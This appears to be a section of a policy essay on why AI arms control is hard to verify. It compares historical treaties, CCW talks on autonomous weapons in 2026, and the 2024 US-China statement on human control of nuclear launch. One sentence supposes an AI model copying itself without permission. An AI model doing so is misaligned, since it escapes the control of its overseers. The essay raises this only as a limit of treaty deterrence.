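Three of the four treaties in this section restrict only use, or use and transfer. A ban on use is often easier to monitor than a ban on development, because gas and mines injure people, usually in front of witnesses. A state can violate a ban on development for years without outsiders noticing, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

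States mostly have to enforce arms control themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force them to comply, so they rely on reciprocity, and a state that breaks an agreement can expect others to develop the weapon too. This deters a state from cheating only if it expects others to find out.

The use of a weapon can also go unnoticed. The American cloud-seeding campaign ran for about four years before a newspaper columnist revealed it in 1971, because the rain it may have caused looked like any other rain. Some banned uses of AI would also be harder to notice than a gas attack. If a government used AI to manipulate voters abroad, the victims might notice a change in opinion without knowing what caused it. A cyberattack on a power station is obvious, but investigators may not be able to tell who launched it or whether an AI system carried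 it out.

An AI treaty modeled on the Geneva Protocol might need few inspectors. Governments could keep their offensive cyber agents but promise not to use them first against targets such as hospitals or power grids. They would give up much less than under a ban on building such agents, and fear of retaliation in kind would partly replace verification. That deterrent would be weaker than it was with gas, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation. Countries without such agents would have as little protection as Ethiopia had against Italian gas attacks.

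A no-first-use promise would not stop a model from copying itself without permission, because no government makes that decision and so there is nobody to deter.

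## Telling a real verification obstacle from a pretext

Governments have mostly insisted on inspections for the weapons they valued, and many then refused to let inspectors in. Such a refusal can reflect a real danger or hide a decision made for other reasons. In 2025 and 2026 limits on AI were hard to verify, but the American government behaved as though it would have refused most of them anyway. China's position is harder to judge because nobody made the Chinese government an offer that would have tested it.

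### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating doesn't sufficiently explain why rivals so rarely limit their weapons, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect. If inspections revealed any cheating at once and revealed nothing else, two rivals would always do better with a deal than with an arms race. Each could respond to cheating just as it would have without a deal, and until then both would save the cost of the weapons.

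A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show inspectors how to attack it. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection does both. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. The trade-off doesn't arise if spies and satellites can do the checking.

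Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to go to that office, because it was also responsible for hiding weapons work. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and recordings show his officials worrying about the regime's safety. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

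Britain had the opposite worry in the early 1930s, that inspectors would find too little. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had sunk to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. If inspectors had revealed this, France might have concluded that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worthless. But France insisted on inspections, so the powers never agreed to limit armies and air forces. They did limit warships, which spies could count.

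The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Their theory also assumes that weapons cost money and earn none. AI does earn money, so limiting it means giving up income even if inspections are perfect and harmless.

### Where AI falls

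The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also ask how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. The table gives some of their results.

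| Technology | Telling military from civilian uses | Range of uses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Easy | Narrow | Treaties with various kinds of checks |
| Nuclear technology | Hard | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Easy | Wide | Treaties that each side checked with its own intelligence |
| Satellites and spacecraft since about 1970 | Hard | Wide | Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |
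| AI | Hard | Wide | Vaynman and Volpe expect controls to fail |

The full study covers 24 technologies over 29 periods. The researchers rated the periods themselves, judging 23 to be strong support for their theory and none to be evidence against it.

The talks on anti-satellite weapons ran into both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1978 Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could expose sensitive information. The two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979, while the space talks were stalling, so bad relations alone don't explain the failure.

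Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. A company and an army can train a model on the same chips with the same methods, and an operator can switch a civilian model to military work by changing its instructions. Vaynman and Volpe expect that inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems, and that governments would refuse because the same algorithms may run in many other military and commercial products.

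The study's forecast is less certain than its table makes it look. The study excludes technologies such as electricity because they only enhance other weapons, but much military AI does the same. It concedes that one reason states have never limited these technologies is that they would gain little from mutual restraint. If AI resembles electricity, the lack of a treaty could have the same cause.

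The difficulty of verification also depends on what the red line prohibits. A cap on all large training runs would apply to companies and armies alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which spies could probably have checked but which would have deprived the civilian economy of cars and lorries. A cap on AI training would likewise be easier to check than a ban on military AI, but more expensive, because it would also restrict companies.

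Governments have sometimes accepted very intrusive nuclear inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's narrow use, since a visit to a power station reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military worry. Finke instead attributes the acceptance to a strong belief in the danger, and notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or more. If Finke is right, a stronger belief in the danger of AI could lead governments to accept inspections without any change in the technology.

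For technologies like AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. That favours prohibiting certain uses of AI over limiting the models themselves. Observers would look for the effects of an action, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

### An illustrative inequality

A simple inequality helps to separate the possible reasons for a refusal. It is an illustration with invented numbers and much cruder than Coe and Vaynman's model. A state joins a ban if

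*B* > *c*(1 − *d*)*L* + *S*,

where *B* is the benefit of mutual restraint, *c* the chance that the rival cheats, *d* the chance of detecting this in time, *L* the loss from undetected cheating, and *S* the value of the secrets lost to inspection. (*S* and *L* meant other things in the earlier formulas.) Let *B* be 10 and *c* be 0.3.

| Case | *L* | *d* | *S* | Right-hand side | Does the state join? |
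|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor weapon, no detection | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Decisive weapon, no detection | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 | No |
| Decisive weapon, discreet inspections | 100 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Decisive weapon, revealing inspections | 100 | 0.8 | 8 | 14 | No |

Verification is a real obstacle if better detection or less revealing inspections would make the state join. If the state would not benefit from the treaty (*B* is zero or negative), it will refuse even when every violation would be detected (*d* is 1) and inspections would reveal no secrets (*S* is 0). Its complaints about verification are then a pretext.

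Many governments probably fall in between. With *B* at 1 and the decisive weapon, the state would join only if detection was better than about 97% and the inspections revealed nothing. It could sincerely ask for near-perfect verification, but mainly because it saw little benefit in the ban. From outside, such a government looks much like an insincere one.

The inequality leaves out how its terms affect each other. A higher chance of detection should deter cheating, so *c* falls as *d* rises, but *S* usually rises too, because inspectors who see more also learn more. It also leaves out that both sides have to find the deal worthwhile, and their numbers may differ. Finally, detection helps only if someone acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations and keeps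 to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, an 80% chance of detection gives less protection than the formula implies.

This account also leaves out politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that a government may avoid talks because it fears that looking eager will force it to make concessions in other disputes, such as the war in Ukraine. Domestic change can also make agreement between rivals possible, through the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book.

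### How many inspections for a nuclear test ban?

The United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing about inspections for several years before they disputed whether to allow seven a year or three. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit suspicious sites. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". In a letter of 19 December 1962, described in the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev again accepted up to two or three inspections a year.

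The United States then lowered its demand to 10 and finally to seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written at the time, puts the initial American demand at 10 to 12, lower than TIME's figure, but the demand fell in both accounts.

The extra visits would have raised the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose a country has 100 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would catch at least one test 14% of the time, and seven visits 31% of the time. Neither chance is close to certainty, though inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many visits it needed.

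Technical doubt was only one of the difficulties in the nuclear test ban talks. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American study of cooperation with rivals, also cites domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion. Western governments also thought a ban without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent for later treaties, according to ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which draws on interviews with diplomats.

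In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a choice between a full ban with inspections and an uninspected ban that left out underground tests, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept the uninspected kind. The three governments signed it 21 days after their talks opened in Moscow.

Years of deadlock over a nuclear test ban ended within weeks once the negotiators no longer had to agree on inspections, which is good evidence that inspections had been a real obstacle. But the partial ban also restricted the superpowers much less than a full ban would have. Both could keep developing weapons through underground tests, and they carried out most of their tests after 1963. Allowing underground tests removed both the inspection problem and most of the military disadvantage of a ban, so we can't tell which mattered more.

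The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 provides better evidence, because detection improved while the ban stayed the same. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, when opponents argued that tiny tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. The treaty's monitoring network now has about 300 stations that check for tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces in the air. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including a very small one in 2006. In 2012 a panel of the US National Academies found that monitoring was better than experts had predicted in 1999. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

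The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and the United States, China, Russia and India are among those missing. India's main complaint in 1996 was that the existing nuclear powers could keep their weapons, which better monitoring could not have resolved. The American record is more ambiguous. The smallest tests remain hard to detect, and the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force, so a senator could still sincerely object on verification grounds. But the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, even without those inspections, which suggests that many opponents mainly wanted to keep the option of testing.

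### American demands on Soviet missiles

The United States changed its position on missile limits when verification became easier. In 1964 it proposed a freeze on long-range missiles with extensive inspections, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s Washington had dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the Soviet Union's move of its military missiles into hardened silos, which made them easier to tell apart from space rockets, still launched from open pads. On either account, the American concern about verification had been real. Other historians point out that the Soviet Union had also caught up in nuclear strength by then, which made a deal more attractive to both sides.

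The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered smaller weapons on mobile launchers, which could escape satellites by moving at night. The United States at first demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. Then its officials considered what Soviet inspectors would see at American sites in return, including stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended doing without inspections, and the United States concluded that it could not accept the inspections it had proposed.

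The Americans instead asked for permanent access to one missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In the inequality, the sensor lowered *S* for both sides and kept *d* high enough, even though the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations.

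A demand for strict inspections can also be a bluff. Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* describes American proposals that the United States would not have considered safe for itself. It made them because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and lose the moral high ground. In 1984 the office of the US defence secretary wanted to propose unimpeded access to all military and government sites under a chemical weapons treaty. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept.

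### Signs of a pretext

These cases suggest some signs that a verification objection is a pretext, although each sign also has an innocent explanation. The table's last column applies these signs to the United States and AI.

| Sign of a pretext | Innocent explanation | United States and AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Demands rise each time the other side meets them | The state has found new ways to cheat | No known demands for China to meet |
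| The state won't fund or test verification | A treaty looks too remote to justify the cost | Little public money for checks on chips |
| It demands inspections it would refuse at home | Negotiators have not yet consulted the military | No known demand of this kind |
| It rejects limits that need no verification | It fears that binding limits will follow | Refused non-binding principles on military AI |
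| It never says what evidence would be enough | The activity may really be impossible to check | David Sacks said that China's compliance was impossible to check |

The refusal to fund or test verification needs more careful interpretation than the others, because the research costs little compared with the stakes. Patell and Guest warn that a state expecting a decisive advantage from AI could pay for signals of good intent and wait until it was strong enough to break its commitments. If 90% of sincere governments and 60% of insincere ones would fund verification research, funding it would raise the odds that a government is sincere by only half, while refusing would cut those odds to a quarter of their earlier value.

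During the test-ban dispute, the US Defense Department paid for a large programme of seismic research and a worldwide network of about 120 seismograph stations. Publicly known grants for chip-based AI verification totalled only a few million dollars a year. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a test ban was already under negotiation and no AI treaty was. Still, a government that considered missing verification the main obstacle to a treaty it wanted would probably have spent more by late 2026, or at least announced plans to.

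The strongest sign that the United States uses verification as a pretext is its refusal of the non-binding A Coruña principles on military AI. A state that objected only to the lack of verification should have accepted them, because both *L* and *S* were close to zero.

Other evidence suggests the objection was sincere. Trump's advisers did fear Chinese cheating. Sacks supported the 2024 nuclear understanding but not a slowdown, as the inequality predicts for a sincere official, because *L* is far larger in a slowdown. If a secret lead in AI could be decisive and inspections would expose the algorithms behind it, his objection would be reasonable even for someone who wanted a deal.

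Trump's 2025 offer of an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons also suggests that his government did not oppose verification in general. But little came of the offer, so it is weak evidence that his government was ready to build the verification it said was missing.

The American lead makes a pretext harder to identify. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The leader in a race gains less from mutual restraint and has more secrets to lose, so *B* is lower and *S* higher for Washington than for a government trying to catch up. Both differences make Washington more likely to refuse, even if its objections are sincere. But Trump said publicly that he intended to keep the lead, so better inspections would address the smaller part of his objection. Verification was therefore probably a pretext, in the narrow sense used here, when American officials cited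 it against a general slowdown. There is too little evidence to judge whether the same is true of narrower bans, because no American official is known to have rejected one as unverifiable.

China's reported refusal to open model weights to outsiders fits the transparency-security trade-off well, since the weights are what a rival would most like to steal. But we can infer little from it about whether China would accept checks that kept the weights secret. For comparison, the Soviet Union agreed to inspections under the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 while refusing them at home. As Coe and Vaynman note, this suggests that it objected to inspections only where they threatened its secrets, not on principle.

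The United States could put the same question to China by proposing visits in each country to a data centre that runs only published models, followed by confidential tests on a jointly guarded computer. If China accepted, its objection was probably to exposing secrets. If it refused even the visits, that explanation would look weaker. The United States would also have to say whether it would admit Chinese inspectors.

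## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch as test cases

If undefined terms and missing verification were holding governments back, governments should move closer to agreeing on a red line as those problems shrink. Autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person approving each attack, are a good test. In September 2026 governments agreed on a working description of these weapons, but two months later they still would not commit to a binding treaty. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is nearly impossible to verify, yet the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle behind it in 2024.

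### Competing definitions

Talks on autonomous weapons began in May 2014 under the CCW, the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Governments already had a definition to start from in a 2012 US Defense Department directive, which called a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's university).

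In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition. The weapon had to be lethal, work without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. That year China also said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but few generals would want a weapon they could not stop. Israel's Harpy, a drone China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. It fits the American definition but not the Chinese one, because it doesn't learn.

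British military doctrine also defined "autonomous" narrowly, but in a different way, reserving the word for machines that understand a commander's broader intentions, which no weapon of the time could do. With definitions like these, a government could condemn autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned or planned to build.

The United States did cite the lack of a shared definition in early 2023, when a State Department spokesman said it was not the right time to negotiate a binding instrument because states had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they meant and what the problem was (Breaking Defense, 2023). But it had already rejected a binding agreement in December 2021 and proposed a voluntary code of conduct (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). It could evidently draft prohibitions when it wanted to, since according to a 2024 US submission,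 it and several other countries had written draft articles on autonomous weapons that included prohibitions based on existing law.

### The description agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked an expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

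Paragraph 25 of the report contains an agreed characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers weapons and technical components that operate together and can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the full wording and explains what it leaves unclear.

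The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated combination" of parts. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. The final text drops the functional integration requirement, so a sensor in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could help find a target, even if nobody designed it for that. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new words meant the same as the old ones, but Sari doubts it.

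According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair also put on record his interpretation that the paragraph applies to a system based on what it can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A drone that can search a valley and choose among whatever tanks it finds fits the description, while one that can only attack a particular tank column its commander has identified apparently does not.

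The chair called the text a "working characterization", and several governments accepted it because it did not bind them. Portugal said the group could be more flexible because it was not negotiating a treaty. Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraph was only descriptive, that the report created no new obligations, and that the work should never become the basis for a binding instrument. Governments might reopen the wording in treaty talks, where Sari expects the unresolved questions to return.

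### What the final text left out

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the report. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Politis, a Cypriot outlet relaying the Washington Post, describes the American and Russian role as decisive.

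Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but several governments also complained about the same deletions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records Brazil, Cuba, Ireland and Norway regretting the removal of the wording on predictability and traceability. Norway also regretted losing a requirement that a human authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for late changes, but none of these governments said publicly who had asked for which deletion.

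Delegations disagreed over the legal force of one paragraph, although everyone understood the disputed words. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, so he removed the whole paragraph.

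Other deletions may have had better technical grounds. The chair said that some delegations did not regard certain terms as agreed concepts in humanitarian law, so he added explanations to the draft. He probably meant predictability and related terms, which the final text omits. The United States said its main concern was to state the law accurately, since countries belong to different treaties. Governments could sincerely disagree about what "explainable" means, but earlier drafts had contained these terms and most governments seem to have been content with them.

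### Votes and national positions

In autumn 2026 a UN committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross places the vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, where every member state has a vote. Press reports often attribute it to the General Assembly itself. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining.

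In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, which called for no more than informal consultations. The United States and Israel joined them in autumn 2025, when the First Committee voted on a stronger text. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025), that text called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The United States therefore opposed such resolutions most of a year before governments agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and the agreement did not change its vote.

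Reports of the November talks conflict over which states support a binding treaty. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying The Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the states opposed to a new binding law. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, says France and Germany wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one. The table compares these reports with what the governments said officially in September.

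| Government | Official statements in September 2026 | Later votes and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies | Voted against the resolution; proposed a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Saw no convincing argument for new restrictions; each state should choose its own form of human control | Voted against; blocked the conference agenda |
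| China | Supported developing rules under the CCW and a mandate acceptable to all | Abstained; Antena 3 describes China as supporting or open to a protocol |
| France | Would accept a mandate to negotiate, or another that won consensus | Reports conflict |
| Germany | Wanted a "meaningful instrument", without saying whether it should bind | Reports conflict |
| United Kingdom | Wanted a new mandate with broad support | Antena 3 lists it against a binding law |
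| Türkiye | Opposed any step towards a binding instrument | Antena 3 lists it against a binding law |

The reports on France and Germany may both be partly right, because a government can support negotiations without insisting that the result be binding. Neither country said in September that it rejected a treaty. China's official statement was equally non-committal, and a French researcher quoted by The Times of Israel described its "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

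### The November conference

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK. Antena 3 relays that diplomats told The Guardian Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks, while American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. In September Russia had called the CCW, where it has a veto, the best possible forum and warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

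The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument and explained why in a working paper. It argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful, and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it, whereas governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed.

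Only the argument about updating rules resembles the technical explanation for the lack of a treaty, and the proposed timetable weakens that argument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, while the United States wanted five years for its non-binding alternative. The concern about separate rules is more serious, because a treaty might restrain American allies while Russia stayed outside, and better inspections would not solve that problem.

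The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group may recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so the result could still be either the voluntary guidelines Washington favours or the treaty Brazil wants. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

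### What the refusals show

The American position on a binding treaty stayed much the same while the definition problem shrank:

| Date | State of the definition | American position |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | No agreed text | Rejects a binding agreement and proposes a code of conduct |
| Early 2023 | States disagree about which weapons they mean | Cites this disagreement as a reason not to negotiate |
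| Autumn 2025 | The expert group is still drafting | Votes against a resolution that looks ahead to negotiations |
| September 2026 | The expert group agrees on a working characterization | Welcomes it as something that had "long eluded us" |
| Autumn 2026 | Unchanged | Votes against a call for negotiations |
| November 2026 | Unchanged | Proposes five years of work on a non-binding instrument |

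The United States named undefined terms as an obstacle, later praised the group for agreeing on a definition, and still refused to negotiate a treaty. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test in the AI talks so far, and it makes undefined terms look like a poor explanation for the American refusal. Russia's case is clearer, because it sees no need for new restrictions whatever the definition.

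The agreed definition may still have helped. The 2023 mandate called for elements of an instrument, and the 2026 mandate calls for the instrument itself. Governments would have found that step harder without knowing roughly which weapons they were discussing. SIPRI (2025) had already judged that states shared some common ground but that further progress would take more political will and leadership.

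Some governments could reply that the obstacle had shrunk but remained. The United States still wanted more work on how the law applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Singapore also wanted more detailed discussions and warned that a premature treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective. Norway answered that governments could settle the open questions during negotiations, with help from experts, as they had done for explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s. Waiting until every technical question was settled would give any unwilling government a reason to delay.

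### Checking human control

Agreeing on a definition would not give states a way to check compliance. Many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones (2026). Wreckage would rarely show whether a person or the drone had chosen the target. In November 2026, press reports conflicted on whether anyone had used fully autonomous weapons. An AFP report in the Times of Israel said Russia had reportedly used them in Ukraine, while a DPA report cited by IBTimes UK said experts had no evidence that such weapons were in use.

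Researchers have proposed that each weapon keep a sealed electronic record of who approved every attack, which inspectors could examine later. A state might falsify the records or change the software in wartime. Even accurate records would not show how carefully a person had considered each approval. According to Antena 3, journalists have reported that the US Army wants to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with the help of AI. If 20 officers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The record would show 1,000 human approvals, but governments could still disagree about whether humans were in control.

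Verification is therefore a real problem, and a government might refuse a ban because of it without saying so. An army that obeyed a ban could lose badly to a rival that secretly ignored it. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, raised a similar worry when he warned in a speech against "quoting laws to men with swords", though he was not talking specifically about autonomous weapons. Türkiye also insisted that the report not require anyone to share source code or training data, which an inspector might well need to see.

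At the September meeting, neither the United States nor Russia said that a ban would be impossible to verify, and the American working paper gave other reasons for opposing one. The same convention had already produced the blinding laser protocol, which has no inspectors. The difficulty of verification looks like at most an additional reason for refusing a ban.

### The effect of consensus

The CCW's consensus rule is another explanation. If each of its 128 parties had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, at least one would object 72% of the time. A failure under this rule is therefore weak evidence of what most governments want. In early September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's parties, according to Human Rights Watch. The talks had also lost time to procedure before. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a 2025 meeting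 of the parties that shrank from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes.

The consensus rule let Russia block the binding treaty the majority wanted, but Russia's agreement would not have been enough, because the United States also opposed one. The majority could have negotiated its own treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Several countries hesitated because the main military powers would probably not have joined, so the treaty would not have bound the states with the most advanced weapons.

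### Human control over nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections and did not define "human control". The statement was political, so neither country took on a legal obligation.

The principle doesn't settle every case. Suppose an AI system reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends a response, and the president has ten minutes to decide. If he approves the recommendation, a human has made the decision, but he has relied entirely on a machine for the facts. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording covers the warning as well as the order to fire.

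Verifying either promise would be extremely hard. Inspectors would need to examine the command systems that each country hides most carefully, and what they learned could help an enemy disable those systems. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. After the Cold War, outsiders learned about it mainly from people who had worked on Soviet systems, and specialists still disagree about how much of it was automatic.

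Biden and Xi could accept an unverifiable principle because they gave up little by doing so. Leaders rarely want to hand the decision to start a nuclear war to anyone else, including a machine. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger, but the American promise would not have added to that danger. In the earlier inequality for joining a ban, suppose that the rival has a 90% chance of cheating, that nobody can detect it, and that no secrets are lost to inspection. If the loss from undetected cheating is only 1, a benefit of 1 is enough to justify the promise. For autonomous weapons that might decide a war, the loss could be 100, and the benefit would have to exceed 90.

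In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of using AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. Nearly 120 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. General Assembly resolutions of this kind create no legal obligations and no inspectorate, so a lack of verification is an unlikely reason to reject one. The United States had already promised not to let machines launch missiles, so its vote did not mean that it wanted them to. The resolution covered command systems as a whole, where armed forces may want AI for warning and planning, and it came from a forum in which countries without nuclear weapons outvote those that have them.

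American support for the principle appears to have survived the change of president, since David Sacks called the 2024 understanding a success. In November 2026, American officials said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3. The discussion reportedly concerned battlefield weapons, not nuclear launch, and the United States was still unwilling to accept a binding treaty.

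### Comparing the two cases

Both leading AI powers supported the principle on nuclear launch, even though it is harder for outsiders to check than most battlefield uses of autonomous weapons. Military value explains the difference in support better than technical readiness does. Armies already rely on partly autonomous drones and want better ones, while no government says it wants a machine to decide on nuclear war. Two cases can't prove this, especially since Biden and Xi needed only each other's agreement, while the CCW needed agreement from 128 governments.

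The nuclear statement is also limited evidence about binding treaties. It shows that two rivals will state a shared limit without verification when they already intend to observe it. They might still demand inspections before accepting the same limit as law, because a legal promise is harder to abandon and other countries could cite it in disputes over early-warning systems. Neither government has proposed a treaty on nuclear launch decisions, so there is no refusal that could show what they would demand.
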